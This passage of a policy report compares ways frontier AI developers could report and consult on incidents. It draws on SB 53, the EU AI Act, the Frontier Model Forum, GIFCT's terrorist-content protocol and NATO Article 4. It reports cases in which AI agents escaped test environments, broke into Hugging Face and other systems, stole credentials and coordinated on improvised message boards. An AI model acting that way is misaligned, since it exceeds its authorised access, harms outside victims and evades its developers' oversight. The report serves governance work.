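| AI Act, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face reported little effect on its services, and may not be critical infrastructure | probably not |
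| AI Act, breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | no public finding of one | unclear |
| AI Act, serious harm to property or the environment | compromised servers and stolen credentials | arguable |

The deception clause is the only clause in California's SB 53 with a real chance of applying, and it has three conditions. First, the agents must have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. They escaped through flaws in a server and communicated on an improvised message board, which a court might or might not consider deceptive. Second, the clause exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit, but this exception probably does not apply because the test was designed to elicit hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. Third, the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports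 that OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which suggests such an increase but is hardly an admission of one.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His choice of claims is consistent with SB 53 not covering the breach, but he may have preferred the remedies of the older laws. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

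In Europe, the best argument that the incident had to be reported is that it seriously harmed property. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets linked to hacking tests, but the agents also reached passwords and ran their own code on a production machine. Whether this counts as serious harm depends on terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined, as DLA Piper notes. The event seems to fit the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. But a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory definition, so it probably does not settle the question.

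Even a serious incident might fall outside the EU AI Act if it happened during a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably covers the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. MLex (2026) found lawmakers and legal experts debating whether the Act needs updating, because its text is unclear about what happens when a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

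One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, and this supports a duty to report. A breach involving only unreleased models would lack that link to the European market, even if it did more damage. The Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and may eventually clarify the matter.

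OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office anyway. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company did not report another case, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Accounts differ on a third case, in which thousands of agents used a German wiki as a message board. Hennis took a Commission spokesman's remarks to mean that OpenAI had reported it, but Euractiv later wrote that the company had not. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which incidents a company has reported, let alone which ones it had to report.

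### Choosing a trigger for developers

When OpenAI's responders discovered the server takeover on 5 July, they knew of no injury, disrupted infrastructure or outside victim. Of the definitions in the table, only California's deception clause would plausibly have required a report. A consultation trigger copied from these laws would therefore not have prompted a meeting that day, when it had the best chance of preventing the attack.

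A much broader trigger would have prompted a call that day, and on many others. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, though it had made only 27 public, according to IBTimes UK. The allegations are unproven, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. But if each had led to a call, one company would have called its competitors about three times every two weeks, even if the incidents were spread over a full year. Grouping incidents by root cause, as European financial firms must, would greatly reduce the number of calls. Eighty incidents might come from a handful of faults, and a company would need to call only when a new fault appeared or an old one got worse.

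The wording also affects who can tell whether an incident must be reported. To apply California's deception clause to the July breach, someone would need the agents' transcripts. To apply the European testing exemption, they would need to know which models took part and whether each was on the market. OpenAI had all of this information. Hugging Face could describe the damage, but at first it did not know whose agents had caused it.

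A trigger based on which computer systems a model accessed would depend less on the developer's interpretation. Developers could agree, for example, to consult one another whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system. This would have covered the server takeover on 5 July and the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims, and victims could often confirm the access from their own logs. It would not cover stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon, so those would need separate triggers.

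Even with this wording, people could disagree about whether an event counts. Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv. If OpenAI alone could call a meeting, whether one took place would depend on its own account of the event. The laws already give outsiders some ways to raise incidents themselves. Members of the public can report incidents through California's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and people who work with AI providers can write anonymously to the AI Office. However, the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a victim like Hugging Face might need another way to report.

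Developers would also have to keep a call to competitors separate from a legal report. Hennis notes that signatories of the EU Code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, that covers only reports to authorities. If a company consulted competitors about an event and then decided it was not serious enough to report, it would have created a record that a regulator might later ask about. Its lawyers may prefer to file a report before calling competitors, and SB 53 would give them up to 15 days to file.

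## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Since March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement for warning one another about dangerous flaws. It was in force throughout the agent breaches of summer 2026. The agreement gives members a confidential channel and some legal protection for using it. As far as anyone outside the Forum can tell, it does not require members to say anything after an incident.

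### What the companies agreed to share

The Forum's founders launched it in July 2023 and asked it to set up trusted ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. It began with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It also spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what rivals could exchange. It then announced a voluntary agreement, restricted to members and signed by all of them, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

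The agreement covers three categories of information. The examples in the last column are invented, but they follow the Forum's own.

| Category | What it covers | What one company might tell another |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | a prompt that gets several companies' models to write working malware |
| Threats | attempts to gain access to frontier models without permission, or to manipulate them | the internet addresses of hackers who are trying to steal model weights |
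| Capabilities of concern | abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | test results showing that a new model can carry out a cyberattack on its own |

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the agreement's scope narrow. It wants members to share information about serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Recipients may use what they learn only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's May 2026 brief, including testing models, improving safeguards and fixing flaws in their own systems. If Company A told Company B that it had halted a training run because of a flaw, B could check its own runs, but it would break the terms if it used the news to time a product launch. It would be very hard to prove that B had done so.

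The Forum argues that a short list of topics brings in the engineers who are building the fixes and spares them irrelevant messages. But a short list may not cover an unexpected incident. OpenAI's discovery that its agents were getting out of a test environment would probably qualify, because the Forum's examples of worrying capabilities include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. Other developers could have acted most quickly on the news of the open internet connection at Irregular, the testing company that several of them shared, but this qualifies less clearly. It was a wrong setting at a contractor rather than a flaw in a model or an attack on one, although a generous reading of the first category might include it.

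The Forum has published much less about how members exchange the information. It describes a legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It does not explain in its public documents whether each warning goes to all six companies or only to those the sender picks, whether the Forum's staff read it, or whether the sender can stay anonymous.

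### What the Forum says members have shared

In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May it went slightly further, saying that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member companies.

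Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that the mechanism was working and that all six members were party to it. But Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, gave no example of a warning that had prevented harm. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to the government. These requests suggest that members, or at least their lawyers, were still unsure how much they could share. Meserole also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, which would benefit the Forum, and argued reasonably that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions.

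All of this evidence comes from the Forum or its director. The Forum has not published the number of warnings, named a flaw that one member fixed because of another member's warning, or invited an outsider to check. It has a reason to report success because it is describing its own members' cooperation. Confidentiality would stop it from publishing its best examples, but it could still publish how many warnings members sent in each category and how long they took to arrive. Without such figures, it is reasonable to believe that members shared something useful, but not to assume that they would share the facts of a serious incident at their own laboratories.

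The most specific example is adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's, on a large scale and against the competitor's terms of service. Meserole warned that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The online article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on 6 April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods through the Forum to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models this way. The account is second-hand, but it fits the Forum's own record. The Forum had published a brief on distillation in February, and a footnote in the full *Testimony of Chris Meserole* says that legal guidance on this subject would be especially valuable.

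If the report is right, direct competitors can work together when an outsider is taking something from all of them. They have much less reason to cooperate after an incident at one developer, because that developer bears most of the harm from disclosing it while its competitors get most of the benefit.

### The agreement against the six steps

The table compares the agreement with the six steps of a consultation. The full text is not public, so the agreement may contain provisions that outsiders cannot see.

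| Step | What the Forum has published | Absent or unpublished? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | only members take part | a route for outside alarms appears to be absent |
| Trigger | sharing is generally proactive | a trigger appears to be absent by design |
| Notice | sharing is voluntary | a general duty to notify is absent; any deadlines are unpublished |
| Meeting | nothing on who may call one | unpublished, if a right exists |
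| Concurrence | nothing on voting or joint steps | unpublished, if a rule exists |
| Follow-up | limits on how recipients use information | any checks on compliance are unpublished |

It is fairly clear that no particular event obliges members to share information. The Forum's May brief explains that participants generally share in anticipation of future risks "rather than in response to a defined triggering event", and a duty to notify would be hard to reconcile with the Forum's repeated description of the agreement as voluntary. It is quite possible, though, that any member can ask for an urgent call. A commenter who looked into the agreement wrote in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that they could not find out whether or how the companies would enforce it.

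The members must have some way of reaching agreement, since they have worked on guidance together. But after an agent escapes, they can't wait months for every company to be satisfied before deciding whether to suspend a type of test, as they can when writing guidance.

The Forum considers its channel suitable for near misses, arguing in the May brief that voluntary sharing is generally better than formal reporting for bringing minor incidents and early warning signs to light. The server takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July was this kind of event. OpenAI may have told the other members privately, but the Forum appears to have made no public statement about the summer's breaches. In early September its *Publications* page listed a brief from late July on AI agents and biological tools, but nothing on the breaches.

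For one type of flaw, jailbreaks, the Forum has since developed something that could become a trigger. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable came off the market after Amazon, another Forum member, had supposedly found a jailbreak in it. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that it was still unclear how severe the flaw was, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, as Anthropic wrote when it published a draft severity scale.

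In November, the Forum released its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

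Members could agree to notify one another within a day of finding any jailbreak above a certain score. The Forum has not announced such a rule, and it is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores. The scoring scale also covers only cases where someone bypasses a model's safeguards, so it would not have applied to the summer's breaches.

### Current members, and xAI

Amazon and Meta were the last of the six members to join the Forum, in May 2024. The Forum's list of announcements showed no new members after that, as of early September 2026. Its November announcement quoted executives from every member except Meta, and nobody from xAI. Meta may not have supplied a quotation, so its absence is only weak evidence that it has left.

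There is no public sign that xAI has joined. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to the Forum's best practices, but any company can follow those without being a member.

xAI may be able to take part without joining the Forum. Meserole called the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests that the Forum could let a company sign it separately. In February the Forum also said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but it has not named any that accepted.

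Past distrust between OpenAI and xAI could make sharing information awkward. In August OpenAI said it was not confident that SpaceX, xAI's parent, would use OpenAI's technology within its terms of service. The two companies settled that dispute in December with stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. They could probably still exchange a short warning about an escaped agent, but OpenAI might be much less willing to send the transcripts showing how the agent got out.

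### The responsible-reporting proposal

Before the Forum's members signed their agreement, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a broader arrangement in which developers would report to public authorities, to one another and to independent experts. Two of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

Only governments would learn how a company trains its models and what it is training next. Governments, participating developers and experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, including near misses. The proposal's cybersecurity examples include someone using an AI system to enter a network without authorisation. The summer's break-ins would probably have qualified, although nobody had asked the models to attack a real target.

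Under a principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This gives companies a reason to join and prevents them from taking warnings without giving any. After a serious incident, however, the rule could keep a warning from a company outside the system that has the same dangerous flaw, leaving its users and the public at risk. A consultation mechanism could keep reciprocity for routine exchanges and suspend it for emergencies, though this would weaken the incentive to join.

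The proposal would make outsiders more likely to notice when a company's account is wrong, because experts and officials would see the same incident reports that competitors see. But governments would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and enough independence to judge the reports fairly. Kolt and colleagues expected building this capacity to take significant time and talent.

The proposal also leaves open whether a company should report a set number of days before or after releasing a model, or when the model passes some threshold of capability or risk, and whether competitors should hear on a different schedule from governments. Tying reports to a release or a threshold does not suit an incident such as an agent escaping during a test on a Friday night. The proposal also includes no right to call a meeting, so developers would know more about one another's incidents, but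 it would not bring them together to discuss them.

### Why a company withholds facts, and what might help

Suppose again that Company A's agent has broken into a hospital's servers, and A's engineers want to warn Company B. A's lawyers may object that the hospital could sue, and that a frank message to a competitor would be good evidence against A. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a law that protects companies from liability arising from taking part in reporting. They note that environmental and financial regulation already offer models.

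Only lawmakers could create this protection, because the Forum's members can promise not to use a warning against one another, but their contract cannot bind the hospital or a state attorney general. This safe harbour would still leave A liable for the break-in itself. That seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid a lawsuit by telling its competitors about the incident.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. A can usually describe what its agent did without revealing how it trained the model, and can give a fuller account to a government agency than to B. Kolt and colleagues call this differential disclosure. It would have worked well for the flaws in the server software that OpenAI's agents exploited, because these had nothing to do with OpenAI's training methods. It works less well if the agent misbehaved because of an unusual way of rewarding it during training, since B then needs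 to know what A wants to keep secret.

Sharing can also create security risks. A detailed account of how an agent broke out could help an attacker, and the more companies receive it, the more likely it is to be stolen. A trusted intermediary could hold the full account and send each developer only the part it needs to check its own systems. The Forum is an obvious candidate. But the intermediary would become an attractive target, and it would need engineers available at short notice who could tell which details each developer needed.

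Kolt and colleagues propose that when a company fears for its reputation, its name be removed from reports to competitors but still given to governments. They admit that readers may be able to guess the source from the tests a report describes. Guessing is even easier in a group of six, because each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. Anonymity also causes problems in an emergency. If company A's agent may be inside company B's network, B needs to know whose agent it is and whom to phone. Anonymous reports are therefore better suited to sharing lessons some weeks after an incident.

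Even with all these protections, a company might withhold information because it doubted that its competitors would be equally open. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The group could easily keep the deposit of a member that ignored requests for information, but not that of a member that kept quiet about an incident nobody else had noticed.

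## The internet platforms' protocol for terrorist attacks shown online

Competing internet companies have had an emergency protocol since 2019. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, they publish what triggers it, which body starts it and every time it has been used. They run it through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 to stop terrorists from exploiting their services. GIFCT cannot order a member to remove anything. Among frontier AI developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft have taken part from the beginning, and Anthropic joined in 2025.

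### The protocol that followed Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, most of them as users tried to upload them, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Social networks withhold data on shooting video*. GIFCT's members then wrote the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, it had four conditions, all of which had to hold:

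- a terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence attack has happened in the real world;
- the attacker or an accomplice has live-streamed or recorded video of it;
- the video shows murder or attempted murder;
- the video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it seems bound to reach them.

GIFCT's Operating Board, which includes member companies, then had to formally declare an incident. No single person or company could do so. GIFCT's pages on the protocol do not give the number of votes needed.

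After a declaration, members received updates on the situation and could share hashes of the footage. A hash is a string of numbers, calculated from an image or video, that serves as its digital fingerprint. A platform can calculate a hash for each new upload and compare it with the shared list, without receiving the shared footage itself or any data about the user who posted it. Each company decides under its own terms of service whether and how to act on a match, and also decides how much to use the database, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

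An activation ended when members confirmed that the amount of footage and its potential impact had noticeably decreased. GIFCT then held a debrief. A month before the first real activation, it also held a rehearsal at Europol's headquarters in The Hague, where companies, European police and governments worked through an invented attack.

### Levels of activation

The first version of the protocol had only one level. GIFCT added two lower levels in 2021 and replaced all three with new types in September 2025 (GIFCT, 2025).

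| Type | In use | When it applies | Do members share hashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Incident Protocol | 2019–2025 | attacker's video of murder or attempted murder | yes |
| Content Incident | 2021–2025 | attacker's photos, audio or text showing violence from the attack | yes |
| Incident | 2021–2025 | content of unclear nature, bystander footage, or wide media attention | no |
| Perpetrator Content Incident | since 2025 | any content by the attacker directly related to the attack | yes |
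| Digital Footprint Incident | since 2025 | attacker had a significant online presence but made no media during the attack | no |
| Incident Advisory | since 2025 | facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | no |

GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* calls the new types non-hierarchical. The old levels were meant to reflect how severe the threat was, but they were poor predictors of the amount of material. GIFCT used the top level for a 2023 shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, and by the end of 2025 its database held three hashes from that attack. It used the middle level for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, which produced 119,764 hashes.

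Most communication takes place below all of these levels, so a company can send a quick message about an attack without first showing that it meets any criteria. In 2025 GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents and activated the framework for 14.

### Halle, October 2019

GIFCT first used the protocol on 9 October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in Halle, Germany. According to VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist attack?*, he streamed the attack for 35 minutes on Twitch, a video service that was a GIFCT member through its parent company, Amazon. The Washington Times (2019) reported that five people watched live and about 2,200 saw the recording before Twitch took it down half an hour later.

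GIFCT (2019) published a timeline, given here in German time. The founding companies were in contact by about 2 p.m., and individual companies began searching their own platforms. Witnesses had said the attacker wore a camera, but GIFCT did not confirm a video existed until about 6.15 p.m. The board declared an incident at 7.09 p.m. and ended it at 5.17 p.m. the next day. GIFCT also alerted the German government and Europol.

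GIFCT took more than four hours to learn of the video, and the board took another 54 minutes to decide once it knew. Twitch had removed the recording before GIFCT learned of it, so at least one member had probably known earlier. As with OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026, most of the delay came before anyone called on the group. GIFCT said afterwards that it would streamline its decisions.

After the Halle attack, members shared hashes of 36 distinct videos. Facebook had shared about 800 hashes after Christchurch, and GIFCT said the Halle footage had much less impact online. But the Otago Daily Times reported that GIFCT and the companies would not say how many people had seen it or how many copies their systems had removed automatically. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, found part of the footage on YouTube, inside a neo-Nazi propaganda video uploaded four days after the attack.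 The hashes had evidently not stopped every edited version, even on a founding member's platform.

### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch cut off his livestream within two minutes of the first violence, and at most 28 people watched any of it live. Ofcom, the British media regulator, reviewed the industry's response because Twitch was one of the UK-established video platforms it regulated. Its report, *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), found that millions of people still saw the footage. One of the live viewers probably recorded it, though nobody has proved this.

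GIFCT activated the protocol at 4.52 p.m. local time, about two hours after the attack. It explained why in a public notice about an hour later and alerted the US government (GIFCT, 2022). Its members were well prepared because they had rehearsed an activation four days earlier.

The table compares the Halle and Buffalo attacks with a more recent one in Schongau, Germany. The Schongau figures come from GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026).

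| Attack | Active for | Distinct items that members added |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, October 2019 | 22 hours 8 minutes | 36 videos |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 25 hours 39 minutes | about 740 images and 130 videos |
| Schongau, July 2026 | 23 hours 6 minutes | about 4 items |

The large number for Buffalo shows that people were making many altered copies to get past the platforms' filters. GIFCT pointed out in its debrief, *Incident Response* (2022), that the number does not measure how many people saw the copies.

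Much of the footage was on services outside GIFCT's membership. People uploaded it to small file-sharing sites and then posted links on the large platforms. Facebook told Ofcom that most of what spread on Facebook and Instagram was these links, not the video itself. GIFCT's database could not handle links at the time. It also could not handle PDF files, so members could share hashes of images from the attacker's manifesto but not of the document. GIFCT had announced the previous year that it would add support for both links and PDFs.

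Tech Against Terrorism, a separate initiative supported by the United Nations, alerts any platform where it finds terrorist material. By 19 May, five days after the attack, it had identified 105 unique copies of the livestream and manifesto on 26 platforms. Some of those platforms may have been GIFCT members, but Ofcom concluded that the small sites tended not to be, and so lacked the hashes that could have helped them find the copies.

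Ofcom relied on what companies and experts chose to tell it, without using its formal powers. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had subpoenaed thousands of pages of documents. According to BuzzFeed News, she blamed online platforms mainly for radicalising the gunman, which the protocol does not cover. But she evidently did not think voluntary cooperation was enough, because she also wanted New York to make it a crime for a killer to create images of the killing, with penalties for others who spread them. The Washington Examiner's *New York attorney general calls for social media overhaul post-Buffalo shooting* adds that she asked Congress to amend Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

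### How much the protocol achieves

Some of the experts Ofcom interviewed credited the protocol and the hash database with significantly reducing the spread of terrorist footage since Christchurch. The public evidence for this is weak. Four months after Buffalo, a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, streamed part of his attack on Facebook. GIFCT activated the protocol after both attacks, but the Memphis footage spread much less. Ofcom inferred that the industry's response had very little effect on how far each video spread, and that promotion by a small group of committed extremists mattered more. The comparison cannot show what would have happened without the protocol, but it does show that a low count, as after Halle, is poor evidence of success.

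GIFCT could settle some of this by publishing how many uploads members blocked because of another member's hash, and how quickly. A working group it convened drew up a handbook of possible measures (GIFCT, 2023). GIFCT's annual reports now give the number of hashes from each attack, which is an improvement on 2019, but a hash only shows that someone found a copy. GIFCT has also sometimes been slow to publish, and admitted that its public summary of the Memphis activation was late (GIFCT, 2022).

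Ofcom warned that if one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist, the error can spread to every platform that uses the database. Members can comment on one another's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback. Almost all of that feedback agreed with the label, which is reassuring about those hashes but is little evidence that the other 98 percent are labeled correctly.

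### Wider triggers and more members

Critics also thought the original trigger was too narrow, because it excluded attackers who published only a manifesto or whose victims were filmed by a passer-by. GIFCT responded by adding lower levels in 2021 and new types in 2025. It said the 2025 revision followed a review in which participants raised concerns about AI-generated content around attacks and about people who radicalise themselves.

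The number of activations has since risen steeply. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 activations of the framework from 2019 to 2024, 14 in 2025, and 28 in 2026 up to 10 November. Eighteen of those 28 were footprint incidents or advisories, for which members share no hashes. The other ten involved material made by attackers, compared with two such activations in 2025 and four in 2024, so the broader categories do not explain the whole increase. There may have been more attacks of this kind, or the board may have become more willing to act.

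GIFCT's membership grew from 19 companies in September 2022 to 39 at the end of 2025. TikTok, where some of the Buffalo footage had spread, was among seven that joined in 2025. X, formerly Twitter and a founding member, left that year to concentrate, GIFCT said, on its internal safety work. Members do not necessarily use the hashes. GIFCT listed 23 services that had connected to the database or were doing so, and TikTok and Anthropic were not among them.

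When Ofcom raised the problem of non-members, GIFCT replied that members had to show trust and a shared purpose, and that nothing else kept willing companies out. Its membership criteria include a public ban on terrorist content, a way for users to appeal, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. Companies that fall short can get help to meet the criteria, which GIFCT's own staff have provided since 2025. This helps a small company that lacks lawyers or engineers, but does nothing about a site whose owners are happy to host the video.

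GIFCT has been slower to fix the problem of links. It hoped to add them to the database in the summer of 2022, but its breakdown of the database's contents at the end of 2025 lists only images, videos and about 200 text items related to PDFs. A members' group still had ways to share links on its agenda for 2026.

GIFCT's board has changed less than its critics wanted. In 2021 the consultancy BSR found that only the four founding companies sat on the board, and recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with people from outside the industry within two years. In December 2025 GIFCT announced that members had elected two more companies, Discord and Twitch. GIFCT presented this as reflecting BSR's recommendations. The election gave smaller companies a say but did not give outsiders a vote, though outsiders do sit on an advisory committee and attend debriefs.

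### What AI developers could copy

GIFCT's experience suggests that frequent alerts need not wear people out. In 2025, GIFCT and its members shared information about roughly two attacks a week. OpenAI would have had to call its competitors less often than that to tell them about every incident California alleges. GIFCT and its members could do this because GIFCT has permanent staff who watch for attacks, and because the companies' safety teams, rather than their chief executives, receive the alerts. AI developers could do the same and hold formal meetings about only a small fraction of incidents.

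The Incident Advisory would also suit AI developers, because GIFCT can issue one when the facts are very unclear and change it to another type later. After the server takeover of 5 July 2026, an advisory would have let OpenAI's responders warn others without claiming to know how serious the incident was.

Detection is harder to carry over to AI incidents. A terrorist attack happens in public, and police, journalists and witnesses report it within minutes. Even so, GIFCT needed hours to find the Halle video. When an agent escapes inside a developer's own systems, there may be no witnesses, and the only company that knows is also the one at fault. That company has much more to lose by reporting the escape than Twitch had by sharing a hash, since everyone blamed the gunman for the attack.

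A hash also works because every copy of a video is nearly the same file. A few AI incidents involve something almost as easy to check, such as the open internet connection at Irregular, a list of stolen passwords or the web addresses that rogue agents had used. The cause of OpenAI's breach was harder to pass on in this way. The agents had exploited flaws in particular software, but they had done so in order to pass a test, and another company's models might do the same with quite different software. No company can scan its models for that tendency the way a platform scans for a known video.

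It would also be harder to decide when an AI emergency was over. GIFCT can count uploads and end its response when they fall. At the end of July, Anthropic thought it had found all its break-ins and largely understood them, but it was wrong on both points.

Platforms differ from AI developers most in how much they lose by acting. A platform that removes a film of a murder loses almost nothing, and would probably lose users and advertisers if it kept the film up. Its competitors gain no advantage by leaving their own copies online. A developer that pauses training can fall months behind a rival that continues. GIFCT's members have shown that competitors will share warnings and act on them quickly when they lose little by doing so, but they have never had to decide together whether to give up something valuable.

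## NATO's Article 4: who may call a meeting and who must agree

Any one member of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, can call the others to a meeting under Article 4 of its founding treaty. By contrast, no single company can activate the internet platforms' emergency protocol, because GIFCT's board must first declare an incident. After the meeting, NATO can act only if all its members agree, and the treaty does not oblige them to do anything.

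### What Article 4 says

NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) quotes the article, which commits members to consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", there is a threat to the territorial integrity, political independence or security of any member. The others therefore cannot refuse to meet on the grounds that the threat is unproven. The member calling the meeting does not have to have been attacked, either. Eight members called for consultations on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though Russia had attacked none of them.

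A similar clause for AI would let any developer call a meeting about an incident at a competitor, and the caller would judge whether the harm, near miss or loss of control was serious enough.

NATO distinguishes several levels of consultation. Members may exchange information, tell one another what they have done or are about to do, or try to agree on a joint policy. Turkey called a meeting in July 2015 after terrorist attacks, partly to inform its allies of measures it was already taking. A developer could likewise call a meeting to announce that it had stopped a type of test, without asking the others to do anything.

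Every member has a permanent delegation at NATO's headquarters in Brussels, so ambassadors can meet at short notice. But when Russian jets entered Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, held the consultations four days later. A four-day delay would have been too long for OpenAI's server takeover of 5 July 2026, since OpenAI resumed its tests after two days. Developers would need people on call who could join a meeting within hours.

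### Nine calls and their results

NATO members first invoked Article 4 in 2003, 54 years after the treaty was signed. By September 2025 they had invoked it nine times, and Turkey had made five of those requests.

Article 4 gave Turkey the right to a meeting but did not oblige its allies to act, and two of its calls over the war in Syria had very different results. In October 2012 Turkey asked for consultations after Syrian shells killed five of its civilians. The following month it requested Patriot air-defence missiles, and NATO agreed to deploy them. In February 2020 Turkey called again, after air strikes by Syria and Russia killed Turkish soldiers in the Syrian province of Idlib. NATO consulted but took no action, according to DW's *What are NATO Articles 4 and 5?* (2022). One likely reason is that the Patriots defended Turkey's own territory, whereas helping its troops in Idlib could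 have meant fighting Russia.

The other calls also had varied results. Turkey called a meeting in June 2012 after Syria shot down a Turkish jet, but soon said it would settle the matter by diplomacy alone, according to Kommersant's *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*. Poland called one in September 2025 after Russian drones entered the country, and NATO started an air-defence operation, Eastern Sentry, two days after the drones' entry, according to Mediafax's *Ce măsuri a luat NATO*.

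A meeting that leads to no joint measure may still be useful. A NATO official told Airforce Technology that invoking Article 4 can draw attention to a threat and may deter an attacker. Deterrence is hard to verify, though, and a meeting is unlikely to deter an AI system that has escaped. If developers met but took no joint action, the main benefit would be that each could check its own systems.

Powerful members may see less value in consulting. When NATO adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, the US representative, John Foster Dulles, supported it but said that in a sudden emergency "it was more important to take action than to discuss the emergency". A developer with an escaped agent could reasonably say the same, and its engineers should certainly cut the agent off before joining a call. But someone else can send a short warning in a few minutes, so the emergency is a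 poor excuse for telling no one.

### Why members hesitate to call

Three Russian cruise missiles landed in Poland on 20 November 2026. Poland planned to formally invoke Article 4 but settled for an extraordinary meeting of the Council, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur*. The same article, relaying unnamed sources, says the office of NATO's secretary general had advised members to use Article 4 sparingly, fearing that frequent calls would make it meaningless. Unser Mitteleuropa's *NATO rät Mitgliedstaaten zu Zurückhaltung bei Krisenkonsultationen*, also second-hand, adds that a call puts the alliance under pressure to propose a solution or take a public position.

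Some European members also had reason to hold back because they were unsure how much support the United States would give them, according to a Reuters report relayed in Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*. If a country formally calls for a meeting and gets nothing in response, it shows its enemy that its allies are divided.

So the treaty requires only one member's opinion, but in practice a member may also want some assurance that its request will succeed. Poland lost little by this because it got a meeting anyway, but a developer might lose more. Several developers rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and might hesitate to call a meeting about their supplier's model. It would help if a developer could ask the convener for a routine call without publicly declaring an emergency in its own name.

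### Separate thresholds for meeting, speaking and acting

After the missiles hit Poland, the allies found some steps much easier than others.

| Step | Whose agreement NATO needs | What happened in November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding consultations | one member's, if it invokes Article 4 | ambassadors met on 23 November, without a formal invocation |
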